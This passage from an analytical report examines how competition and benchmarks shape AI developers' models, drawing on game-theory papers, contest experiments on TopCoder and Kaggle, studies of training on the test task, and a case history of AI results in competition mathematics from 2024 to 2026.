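Performance levels need a separate argument. Raman and colleagues repeat the contest in rounds, let each developer's investments accumulate, and measure every developer's gap to the leader in each skill. Their catch-up condition requires improvements to go mainly to the skills with large gaps and to stay in proportion to those gaps. Formally, the sum of gap × improvement over all developers and skills must be at least a fixed positive number β times the sum of the squared gaps. If only one developer trailed, in one skill, by 20 points, and β were 0.1, it would have to gain at least 2 points in the next round.

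The other assumption is diminishing returns, meaning that the improvements from each round shrink toward zero as total investment grows. Under the catch-up condition, improvements can't become tiny while gaps stay large, so the gaps must approach zero too.

The condition is stated in points, so it concerns performance levels. A developer with the same relative strengths as the leader can still trail it by many points in every skill. Developers with opposite strengths can also move closer in points while each keeps the lead in its own speciality.

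If the condition held until every gap in every skill reached zero, however, all developers would have identical capabilities and those specialities would disappear. A crowded field with lasting differences is possible before that point, or if the condition fails in some skills.

The paper also uses more basic assumptions to prove that developers catch up, but these assumptions are demanding. One is that whenever a developer trails in a skill, every kind of investment open to it would improve that skill. This isn't true in the paper's example of lasting specialisation, where money spent on mathematics does nothing for coding, so the proof doesn't cover that example. Developers in the repeated contest also look only one round ahead, whereas a company that builds a data centre has to plan years ahead.

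### Tuning for rank

In the contest so far, investment makes a model better. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study effort that only makes it score better. Each developer starts with a model of fixed quality and can then add post-training, which is training after the main phase, aimed at one benchmark. Its payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of this tuning. The theory rests on four main assumptions:

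- Each further unit of tuning costs at least as much as the last.
- With equal tuning, a better model scores higher.
- Tuning brings smaller and smaller gains, and scores eventually level off.
- The extra tuning that a weak model needs to match a strong one doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

Chen and colleagues checked the assumptions about scores by tuning Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on nine benchmarks, using size as a proxy for quality. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the curves fitted well. But these models come from one family and share most of their training history, so the check is weaker evidence about models that rival companies build in different ways.

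The first result is that if the competition settles, the models rank in order of quality and no developer does any tuning. The last-ranked model can't lose a place, so tuning that doesn't lift it past another model wastes money, and its developer stops. The next model up is then safe without tuning, so its developer stops too, and the same reasoning continues to the top of the ranking.

But the competition has no stable outcome if a developer can overtake the model ranked directly above its own for less than the higher place is worth. Suppose first place is worth 10 more than second, and the runner-up can take it by spending 3 on tuning. The runner-up does so, and the original leader responds by tuning its own model. Once the leader is too far ahead to overtake profitably, the runner-up saves money by giving up, which leaves the leader paying for tuning it no longer needs. If the leader cuts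 back, the cycle can begin again.

Chen and colleagues state without qualification in their abstract that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but their theorem holds only where the reward for overtaking a competitor exceeds the effort required. They estimated how much tuning overtaking takes. On Winogrande, one of the Qwen models needed only 18 training steps, or 144 examples, to pass the next model up. They did not measure what a place in the ranking is worth to a company. They are also inconsistent about which rewards cause the problem. In places they blame flat rewards, but under their theorem the problem comes from steep ones, because a large difference in reward between neighbouring places makes overtaking worthwhile.

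The proposed remedy is for the benchmark's organisers to tune every model on the same data before testing it. After 3,000 steps of this tuning, the fitted curves imply that changing any model's rank would take at least another 384,668 steps. This is far more tuning than the organisers would do, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curves. The general finding that this tuning makes ranks harder to change is easier to trust, because it follows from diminishing returns.

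Raman and colleagues found the same kind of instability in a version of their contest without diminishing returns. When the evaluation strongly rewards a small lead, two evenly matched developers each want to move slightly ahead. If one leads, the other does best to drop out or leap past it. Developers can therefore chase each other endlessly whether investment improves the model or only its score.

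The theory of tuning predicts very little about capability profiles. It predicts that developers will aim at the same test, most strongly where scores are close together, as they are on a saturated test or a new one on which every model does badly. But it assumes that the quality of each model is fixed, so several companies could post large gains on a benchmark without their models becoming more alike. This assumption is also a limitation, because practice for a coding test may make a model better at other programming too, in which case part of the money spent on rank improves real skill.

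### Rewards for winning and for quality

How users choose between models can also affect how similar those models become. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) ask what a new developer would build if it could freely divide a fixed total of quality among tasks. They assume that existing models don't change and that users choose a model separately for each task. Users tend to choose the best model but make mistakes, most often between models of similar quality. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice.

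Suppose there are two tasks, and the only existing model has a quality of 5 on each. If a newcomer has 8 units of quality and splits them evenly, users choose it 27% of the time. If it puts all 8 on one task, users choose it 95% of the time on that task and about 1% of the time on the other, for an average of 48%. A newcomer with 12 units should split them evenly, because users then choose it 73% of the time, compared with 50% if it puts all 12 on one task.

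A newcomer's best strategy depends on its strength because a win rate can't exceed 100%. A weak newcomer would lose on both tasks if it split its quality between them, so it does better to win one decisively. A strong newcomer soon wins nearly every choice on its best task, and any further quality there is wasted. In this example, the newcomer should stop specialising once its total quality reaches 10 units, the same as the existing model's. Donahue and Raghavan prove for any number of tasks and rivals that a sufficiently strong newcomer will equalise its win rates across all tasks.

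Equalizing win rates across tasks can mean copying a rival's strengths. If the existing model in the example instead has a quality of 8 on the first task and 2 on the second, a newcomer with 14 units does best with 10 and 4. That puts it 2 units ahead on both tasks, and it wins 88% of choices, compared with 63% for a balanced model with 7 and 7. The newcomer therefore builds a slightly better version of its rival, and the cosine similarity of the two is 0.99.

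Adding rivals can reverse which strategy is better for the newcomer. If the earlier case had ten existing models, each with a quality of 5 on both tasks, a newcomer with 12 units would win about 21% of choices by splitting them evenly and 50% by specialising. These last two variations are not in the paper but follow directly from its formula. They suggest that whether a developer becomes a generalist depends on its strength relative to the whole field.

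Donahue and Raghavan propose rewarding developers by a weighted win rate, in which each win counts in proportion to the quality of the answer. The newcomer with 12 units would then earn about 8.8 from an even split and 12 from specialising. Under their assumptions, this reward always leads a newcomer to put all its units into one task. Users also gain, because they can choose the specialist for that task. In the example with one existing model, they would get a total quality of about 17 across the two tasks if the newcomer specialised, compared with 11.5 if it split its units evenly.

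The weighted rate resembles sales revenue, where a better product sells for a higher price. A company that earns its money from subscriptions and fees may therefore have less reason to imitate its rivals than one that mainly wants to lead a ranking based on votes. But the result assumes that a developer can keep improving quality on one task at a constant rate, while in practice gains become harder and many tests have a maximum score. Donahue and Raghavan acknowledge this problem and expect that developers would still specialise in a version of the model with a maximum for each task. Specialising would then presumably mean leading in a few tasks, since a developer could no longer put all its effort into one.

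Giving platforms more models to choose from doesn't guarantee more variety for users. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) analyses competing platforms that choose which model to offer their users. In one example, adding a model that performs well for all users leads both platforms to offer it, which leaves users with minority tastes worse off. The paper finds that variety can rise or fall as competition increases.

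### A market that punishes sameness

Competition can instead encourage variety when people who use AI models lose by producing the same thing as each other. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studies writers, artists and other producers who compete for an audience using AI tools. He assumes that rewording a request hardly changes which answers a tool is likely to give, so two people who use the same tool for the same purpose tend to get similar results.

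His simplest example has two producers and two types of content, worth 3 and 2. If both make the same type, they split its value. If both always made the more valuable type, each would earn 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching. In equilibrium, each makes the more valuable type with probability *p* = 4/5. At that probability, average earnings from the more valuable type, 3(1 − *p*/2), equal those from the other, 1 + *p*.

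The audience would be better off if each producer chose the more valuable type with probability 3/5, because the two would duplicate each other less often. Raghavan proves more generally that adding competitors or raising the penalty for similarity makes production more varied, but still less varied than would be best for society.

The same arithmetic could describe two laboratories that choose between research problems worth 3 and 2 and share the credit if they choose the same one. They would both choose the more valuable problem 64% of the time, although they would produce more total value if they both chose it 36% of the time. This example goes beyond Raghavan's paper, but it shows that laboratories can crowd into a rewarding problem even when sharing it reduces the credit each receives. A benchmark that raised the reward for that problem would add to the crowding.

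#### Why the best tool can lose

Raghavan tested the theory on Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and begins with a given letter. Under the usual rules, an answer scores only if nobody else gives it, but in most of his tests, players who gave the same answer shared the point. Six small language models played 25 rounds with different letters and categories, and a seventh judged whether their answers were valid. The players could adjust how random a model's answers were.

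With a single player, Llama 3.1 was the best of the six models and gave a valid answer 92% of the time, against 68% for Phi-3.5. With enough players, Phi-3.5 did better because it had more good answers. Llama 3.1 usually had one good answer but produced many wrong ones when pushed for variety. A benchmark that accepts one answer per question would have ranked Llama 3.1 above Phi-3.5, which is the wrong order for anyone who needed answers different from their competitors'.

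If customers want to stand out, a developer can gain by filling a gap that its rivals have left, even with a model that scores worse on common tests. But this applies only where customers are worse off for getting the same output as others. A novelist loses something when a competitor's tool suggests the same plot, whereas a programmer fixing a bug usually doesn't care whether someone else got the same fix. The incentive to differ should therefore be weakest in mathematics and coding, the subjects that benchmarks cover most heavily. The experiment also tested players' choices among fixed models, so it did not examine whether developers respond to such customers by building different ones.

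### Observations that would separate the theories

Outsiders can test these theories against each other. A model that has just taken first place on a public test should lose much of its advantage on new questions of the same kind if developers mainly tune for rank, but keep it if they mainly build real skill. Narrow wins also suggest tuning, because a developer that seeks only rank has no reason to go far past the next model, but they are a weaker sign because a crowded field produces them anyway.

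A sudden change in a popular leaderboard's weights, while customers' needs stayed the same, would test whether the weights of a shared evaluation influence what developers work on. Under the theory of Raman and colleagues, developers should then put more effort into the skills that gained weight, and those that could improve them most easily should shift the most. If developers didn't respond, customers or common inputs would better explain earlier similarities. A slow change in what Arena's visitors ask wouldn't be a good test, since paying customers' habits may be changing too.

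Donahue and Raghavan's theory predicts that weak newcomers will start with narrow specialities and broaden as they approach the front, and that developers that depend on revenue will stay more specialised than those that compete for votes. If comparative advantage matters more, even the strongest developers should keep their old specialities. Raghavan's theory of producers implies that models will differ more in fiction and marketing than in mathematics and code, and that these differences will grow as more of the models' users compete with one another.

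None of the theories explains why several developers would make a large gain in the same few months. Raman and colleagues assume the common timing by having every developer invest in the same round. If developers were competing for rank, they would tend to make large gains one after another, each in response to the last. Simultaneous gains would need another cause, such as a new benchmark for everyone to target or a training method that becomes available to all of them.

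## Experiments on contests and on training for a test

When several developers make large gains in the same months, they may have been trying to raise the same score, or one may have revealed its method to the others. Company records rarely show which happened, because developers often release scores and methods together, but experiments can separate the two explanations. Economists have run contests in which they controlled what contestants saw of each other's work. Computer scientists have given dozens of AI models identical practice before a test to measure how much of the difference in their scores came from preparation.

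### Rivals' code and rivals' scores

For *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a site where programmers compete for prizes. The problem came from Harvard Medical School. Contestants had to write a program that worked out which gene segments had combined to form a given DNA sequence. The site ran each submission on 100,000 sequences and scored it automatically for accuracy and speed.

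The 733 people who signed up already had skill ratings from earlier contests. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by rating and randomly split each successive three among a closed, an open and a mixed group. Each group had 244 or 245 people and a similar mix of skills. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In the open group, everyone could immediately see each submission with its author and score, and could reuse the code. The mixed group followed the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second.

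| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Fewer people took part in the open group than in the closed group, and those who did put in less effort. They made about three submissions each, compared with seven in the closed group, and reported working 10 hours instead of 14, though only 60% answered that question. The open group's best programs were still much better than the closed group's. Almost all of the open group's participants studied their rivals' work, and those who did looked at 34 submissions on average.

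The open contest also brought scores closer together, but only among the leaders. The best score was 6 points above the 90th percentile in the open group and 24 points above it in the closed group. Further down, the open group's scores were spread out, with a 75th percentile of just 38 and a median slightly below the closed group's, so being able to read the best code evidently did not help everyone equally.

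#### Did the methods become alike?

Three experts read all the programs and recorded which of ten basic techniques each one used. Boudreau and Lakhani count every distinct combination of techniques as one approach. The closed group used 27 approaches and the open group used 19, which they take as a sign that contestants in the open group converged. This is weak evidence because the open group also had fewer participants, which could explain the whole difference. The number of approaches per participant was nearly the same, at 0.59 in the closed group and 0.58 in the open group.

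The spread of submissions over the approaches is a better sign. Two submissions drawn at random, with replacement, would use the same approach about 10% of the time in the closed group and 15% of the time in the open group. This measure depends very little on the number of submissions. Participants in the open group also tried fewer approaches, an average of 1.67 each, compared with 1.96 in the closed group.

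Boudreau and Lakhani add that every open submission used an approach with above-median potential. But they measured an approach's potential by the best score anyone achieved with it, and the open group's leaders scored far higher than anyone else. An approach could rank high just because those leaders had used it.

TopCoder insisted that both groups be able to see scores and rankings throughout, so the scoreboard can't explain the extra convergence in the open group. The shared code probably explains it, although the prizes also differed. Each group had $1,000 a week, which in the closed group all went to the five best programs. In the open group, half went to people whose earlier work the winners said they had used. Boudreau and Lakhani also ran each version only once, so an unusual early submission could have influenced a whole group. This is somewhat less of a concern because the mixed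 group falls between the other two on most measures.

The closed group is the closer match to a public benchmark on its own. Its members had the same task and scoring rule and could watch their rivals' scores rise on a ranking, but they still tried 27 approaches. Every group had a ranking, so it is unknown how much more varied the approaches would have been without one.

### Showing the scores or hiding them

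The best evidence on the effect of scores alone comes from *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2021), which studies contests on Kaggle, a site where entrants compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. The paper's experimental results require fewer assumptions than its results from a mathematical model fitted to past contests.

For the experiment, Lemus and Marshall recruited 220 students at the University of Illinois and randomly divided them into 44 contests of five people. The students had to predict the revenue of 10 restaurants from their distance to a highway, given the figures for 30 others. Each contest lasted ten days, allowed ten attempts a day and paid the winner a $50 gift card. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a live leaderboard.

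Contests without a leaderboard received 31.6 fewer submissions on average. The average across all 44 contests was 23.6, which implies about 39 submissions with a leaderboard and 8 without. The best entry was also less accurate without a leaderboard, by about 30% of the average winning score. About the same number of students took part either way, so the leaderboard mainly affected how long they kept trying.

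This effect is suspiciously large. Lemus and Marshall say that players got no feedback in the contests without a leaderboard. If students couldn't see even their own scores, they had little reason to submit a second attempt, and part of the difference would have nothing to do with rivals.

The fitted model doesn't have this problem, because its players always know their own scores. It covers 57 Kaggle contests with an average of 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000. All of these contests displayed a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall had to calculate what would have happened without one. In their model, a team that has just submitted weighs the cost of another attempt against the improvement in its chance of winning, then either continues or quits for good. They estimated costs and abilities from the contest records and simulated each contest with rivals' scores hidden.

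In the simulations, hiding the scores reduced submissions by about 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average. The stronger teams accounted for the drop in submissions. But in about a fifth of the contests, the best score was higher without a leaderboard. These estimates rest on simplifying assumptions, including that teams do not improve with practice and that the same teams would have entered with or without a leaderboard.

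The Kaggle records also show that total submissions fell by about 2% just after someone noticeably raised the top score, while teams that finished in the top ten sent about 5% more. A breakthrough may make strong rivals work harder and weak ones give up. However, Lemus and Marshall identified the strong teams by their final rank, so those teams may have finished near the top because they kept working.

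Visible scores seem to keep people working on the same problem for longer, but the Kaggle evidence doesn't show whether they use similar methods. Lemus and Marshall use the number of submissions as a proxy for diversity, which the TopCoder results give good reason to distrust. The closed group there made more than three times as many submissions as the open group but tried only 1.4 times as many approaches.

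### A tie for a million dollars

In the Netflix Prize, contestants could see each other's scores and some of each other's methods. Netflix offered $1 million to a team that could improve on the accuracy of its own system for predicting customers' film ratings by 10%. It kept a public leaderboard, and teams that won the yearly progress prizes had to publish their methods.

In June 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a team formed by merging three others, passed the 10% mark. Under the rules, everyone else then had 30 days to beat its score. Many of the remaining competitors merged into a team called The Ensemble. Both teams achieved a 10.06% improvement on the hidden test data. Netflix gave the money to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos because it had submitted about 20 minutes earlier.

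Factors other than the shared target could help explain why the two teams reached the same result at the same time. They had the same data and access to the same published methods, and both had combined a very large number of separate predictions into one. Further gains had become tiny by then, which made a tie more likely. The 30-day rule explains why both teams made their final push in the same month.

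### Contestants and companies

Deadlines strongly affect when contestants submit their work. On Kaggle, roughly 20% of submissions arrived in the last tenth of the contest. AI developers can release a model whenever they like, so contest experiments are a poor guide to whether competing developers will improve their models in the same months.

Copying also took little effort on TopCoder. A contestant clicked on a rival's entry, read the code, changed a few lines and submitted the result. An AI developer that learns a rival's method may need months of work and a large number of chips before it can use it. Published methods should therefore spread more slowly between developers than code did in the open group, especially to developers short of computing power.

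Kaggle contests also reward competitors differently from the AI industry. A Kaggle team that falls too far behind wins nothing, so it makes sense to quit. A developer in third place can still sell its model, perhaps to customers that the leader serves badly, so it has more reason to continue and less reason to imitate the leader. It also doesn't have to wait for a final ranking to be paid, since each good release can bring in customers and investors. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025), the same economists criticise contest sponsors for basing the entire prize on the final ranking, and propose prizes that depend on what happens during the contest. Such contests would resemble the AI industry more closely than the ones they studied in 2021.

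A rival's benchmark table shows a developer only that a score is possible, while a detailed paper or a downloadable model can show how to reach it. This difference doesn't depend on prizes or deadlines, so it should apply to companies too. If the TopCoder results also hold for companies, papers and open models do more than benchmark tables to make research directions alike.

### Giving old models the same practice

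Researchers can give a finished model extra practice and compare it with an untouched copy, which they cannot do with a person. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) used this method in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* to investigate an apparent jump in ability. They tested 56 downloadable models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Models trained after November 2023 scored much higher than older ones that had used the same amount of computing power.

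They chose that month because developers' technical reports had begun to describe training with tests in mind. The makers of Qwen, Olmo and MAP-Neo added questions with model answers to the early phase of training. Stability AI rewrote some of its training text to look more like question-answering tasks. Google and Meta chose the mix of training data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly based on which mix gave better benchmark results. These reports are direct evidence that developers targeted the same benchmarks, and they are more reliable than a table of scores in an announcement because they describe what developers did during training.

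To measure the jump, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this formula to the scores:

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

- *A* is the model's accuracy, and *r* is the accuracy it would get by guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question.
- *C* is the computing power used in the main phase of training. They estimate it as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would have used about 8.4 × 10²² operations.
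- *c* is a threshold on log *C* below which a model does no better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises above it.
- *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of being new at a given level of computing power.

They then trained every model on the same practice material and tested each model again. For MMLU, the material was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved greatly, some from chance level to well above it, while newer ones gained little, so the newer models' advantage practically disappeared.

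As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to create the same advantage on purpose. They gave some of the practice material to copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies pulled ahead by slightly more than the newer models had. When both then received the full practice, the gap closed again. The table gives each gap in percentage points:

| | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
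|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Practised copies' lead over the originals | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

This is the clearest experimental evidence that when developers target the same test, their models can appear to improve at the same time. Models from several developers gained 7 and 19 points, on average, over earlier ones that had used as much computing power. A modest amount of practice reproduced the gain. But the study only compares models from before a certain month with models from after it, so it doesn't show how close together the developers made their gains.

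#### What kind of skill the practice gave

The experiment leaves open whether the newer models' gains were real. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may well have learned some mathematics. If the newer models had gained a real skill from similar problems, training the older models on the same problems would close the gap just as completely. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they object to comparing models that have had different amounts of it.

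Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found out more about what the models had learned for multiple-choice tests. They used ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Testers normally give the model each question without a list of options and measure the probability it assigns to each answer as a continuation. Tested this way, newer models were no better than older ones. The researchers then rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, which lists the options and asks the model to pick one. In this format, the newer models had a large lead, about as large as on MMLU.

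If newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in both formats, so contamination probably doesn't explain most of the lead. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions on any subject, which is a real skill but one that few customers would pay for.

#### What the practice did not change

Models trained with more computing power still scored higher after practice. The formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores, and a model's age contributed almost nothing. Among these models, two developers with similar computing budgets would therefore have had similar scores once their models were equally well prepared. If developers all target the same benchmarks, they could end up differing less in preparation, leaving performance to depend mostly on computing power.

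If models can only guess until they reach the threshold *c*, developers whose computing power grows in step will all cross it at about the same time, and their scores will jump together even if none of them aimed at the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these sudden improvements gradually disappear as models get more practice on the task, and that the skill becomes visible in much smaller models. A developer that prepares for a test could therefore appear to make a breakthrough well before an equally strong rival that hasn't prepared.

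These results all come from models whose developers released them for download and disclosed how much text they had trained on, which excludes the best commercial models. The tests were those popular from 2022 to 2024. The researchers report similar results on five harder benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and on 36 models already tuned for conversation, so the effect isn't limited to two old exams. They did not test agentic coding, where practice takes many steps and costs far more.

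### Practice before every test

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026) extended the idea to 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families. Before each test, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tuned every model on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's own training questions, producing 1,464 tuned models. They wanted to find out whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order once all the models are prepared. Chen and colleagues propose the same tuning for a different purpose, as a remedy for rank-chasing.

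Zhang and colleagues compare two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Without tuning, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they agreed on about 76% of model pairs, ignoring ties. With tuning, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88%. Agreement was higher with tuning for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

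Benchmarks on the same subject had not agreed especially well before. The τ between the two mathematics tests rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, was the most extreme case. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. When a developer's model had looked unusually good or bad at factual questions, in many cases the developer had just prepared it differently.

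Zhang and colleagues found that after tuning, a single number for each model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. The models differed mainly in overall performance, and their relative strengths and weaknesses were much more alike than before. If that holds generally, many of the differences between developers' models come from what each developer has chosen to train for, and developers that all trained for the same tests would lose much of what distinguishes their models.

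There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference, so a single scale from weak to strong should account for most of the variation. Leading models are much closer in overall ability, so differences in their particular strengths and weaknesses could matter more. Second, the tuning produced a separate copy of each model for each test. A company usually wants one model that does everything, and training it for one skill may weaken another.

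Zhang and colleagues also found that how well a model predicted ordinary text before tuning was a good guide to its results afterwards, at least for models that developers had not already tuned to follow instructions. This suggests that the tuning brought out an ability the models already had. It fits the idea that one general ability raises every score, while the developer's choice of practice determines where that ability is visible.

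### Whether practice spreads to other skills

Training a model for mathematics contests may improve its reasoning in general or only its performance in those contests. The experiments described so far suggest that the gains are fairly narrow. Practice with one set of multiple-choice questions helped models on other multiple-choice questions but, judging by ARC and HellaSwag, probably not on the same material in another form. The small model that Singh and colleagues trained on Arena questions also got no better at MMLU.

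Training a model on mathematics can improve or weaken its other abilities. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 downloadable models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other kinds of task. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using different methods. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved outside mathematics, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities.

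The controlled part of that study used a single model of moderate size, so it can't show how far the effects of practice spread in the much larger training runs of leading developers. But it suggests that the training method matters as much as the subject. Two developers training for the same mathematics test could end up with models that have quite different capabilities if one relies on worked solutions and the other on automatic checking.

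Anyone running an experiment of this kind also has to make sure that the practice material doesn't contain the tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check. It concerns training tasks for AI agents that operate a computer by typing commands, and its tests include contest mathematics and airline customer service as well as command-line work. The researchers compared each of their 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and reworded versions of the same task. Without such a check, a model that seemed to have applied its command-line skills to mathematics might simply have seen the problems before.

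If gains from reinforcement learning on one test do carry over to others, comparing scores on famous and obscure tests becomes a less reliable way to tell whether developers are training for the same tests or general ability is rising. A developer that trained hard for AIME might also improve on a little-known logic test that nobody had targeted, and an outsider who saw both scores rise could wrongly conclude that the developer had not targeted any test.

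## Case history: competition mathematics, 2024 to 2026

AIME 2025 appeared in more model announcements than any other benchmark of its year, so if a shared target makes developers improve together, the effect should be visible in competition mathematics. Most of the evidence comes from AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO has six problems, each worth 7 points, that require written proofs. Unlike AIME answers, these proofs need expert markers.

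### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited large-scale reinforcement learning and mentioned AIME in its opening sentence. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had solved an average of 12% of the AIME 2024 problems. According to *How OpenAI's O1 Series Stands Out Redefining AI Reasoning*, o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when it submitted its most frequent answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Rivals' single-attempt scores should be compared with the 74%.

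Two Chinese developers matched that figure on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1, and Moonshot AI reported 77.5% for Kimi k1.5. No contest or conference set that date, and neither company could have learned its method from a paper the other published that day. But both had seen o1's scores and OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning on long reasoning had produced them. Because the announcement gave rivals both a target and a rough direction, we can't tell from the coincidence which mattered more. One company may also have hurried its release to match the other's.

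DeepSeek then published what OpenAI had kept to itself. It trained R1 by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, giving each answer a mark of 1 or 0 and comparing it with the marks of a whole group of attempts at the same problem. (A smaller reward for correct formatting is left out here.) Attempt *i*, with mark *r*ᵢ, then gets this weight:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − the group's average mark) / the standard deviation of the group's marks

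Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them because their scores don't differ. The method therefore needs problems that a model solves some of the time and whose answers a program can check. School contests have produced thousands of such problems.

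DeepSeek also used AIME 2024 to track training. Its paper charts how the accuracy of R1-Zero, a version trained without worked examples, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on that test. This is good evidence that DeepSeek watched the same benchmark as OpenAI during development, not just at release. After the release, any developer with enough chips could read the training method and download the model.

### What the scores were worth

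The 2024 AIME problems had been online for months by the time these models came out. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this issue by testing models on new contests within hours or days of the event. It gives each model four attempts at every question and averages the results. Several developers have cited MathArena scores in release notes, including Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI for Grok 3.

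Researchers looked for contamination by comparing each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams. Because the exams may differ in difficulty, they used human results to match scores across years. A score that put a person in the top 1% one year, for example, should correspond to the top-1% score the next. Many models did better on AIME 2024 than this predicts, often by 10% to 20%. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview beat the prediction by about 40%. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a Harvard and MIT tournament for which fewer developers report scores.

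The inflation could come from memorised answers or from developers using the test to choose settings or versions, which Balunovic and colleagues also count as contamination. Inflation of 10 to 20 points exceeds the gap between o1, Kimi k1.5 and R1, so AIME 2024 can't rank those three. But it is much smaller than the rise from 12% to over 70%, and the same group found that reasoning models still scored well on newer contests.

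By the autumn of 2025, at least six developers had models that could solve most of AIME 2025. These are MathArena's scores for some of those models, in per cent except for the last column. CMIMC is a contest at Carnegie Mellon University.

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | CMIMC 2025 | IMO 2025 (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 16.0 |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 93.3 | 77.5 | 71.3 | – |
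| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.7 | 90.0 | 75.6 | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 90.8 | 92.5 | 83.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 87.5 | 82.5 | 58.1 | 13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 84.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | – |
| Top 1% of human entrants | 84.4 | 66.8 | – | – |

The six models score within 11 points of each other on AIME, the test that everyone reports, but their scores are spread over 32 points on CMIMC. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since a model can't score above 100%. But the ranking also changes, with GLM 4.5 ahead of Grok 4 on AIME and almost 12 points behind it on CMIMC. Anyone who judged by AIME alone would overestimate how alike the developers had become.

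If developers had prepared for AIME in particular, their models' scores should drop more than people's do on a contest such as HMMT. The top 1% of human entrants scored 17.6 points lower on HMMT than on AIME, and none of the six models dropped by that much. The comparison is rough, because the two contests draw different entrants and the problems from both had been online for weeks or months before these models came out. Still, it suggests that developers trained for contest questions with checkable answers in general, which raised AIME scores along with others.

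The models had become good at mathematics that a program can mark, but they were weaker at Olympiad proofs (last column). Grok 4 got over 90% of AIME right but earned only 5 of 42 points for proofs, and many of its first responses were little more than a final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on proofs, though it often cited theorems that don't exist when it was stuck.

### Three Olympiads

The IMO takes place every July, in two sessions of four and a half hours. The table lists the main claims beside the AIME results and shows how many days each came after the first developer reported a comparable score on the same problems.

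| Problems | Developer | Date of report | Score | Who marked it | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | OpenAI | 12 Sept 2024 | 74% | Program | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 79.8% | Program | 130 |
| AIME 2024 | Moonshot AI | 20 Jan 2025 | 77.5% | Program | 130 |
| IMO 2024 | Google DeepMind | 25 July 2024 | 28/42 | Two mathematicians using IMO rules | 0 |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI | 19 July 2025 | 35/42 | Three former medallists | 0 |
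| IMO 2025 | Google DeepMind | 21 July 2025 | 35/42 | IMO coordinators | 2 |
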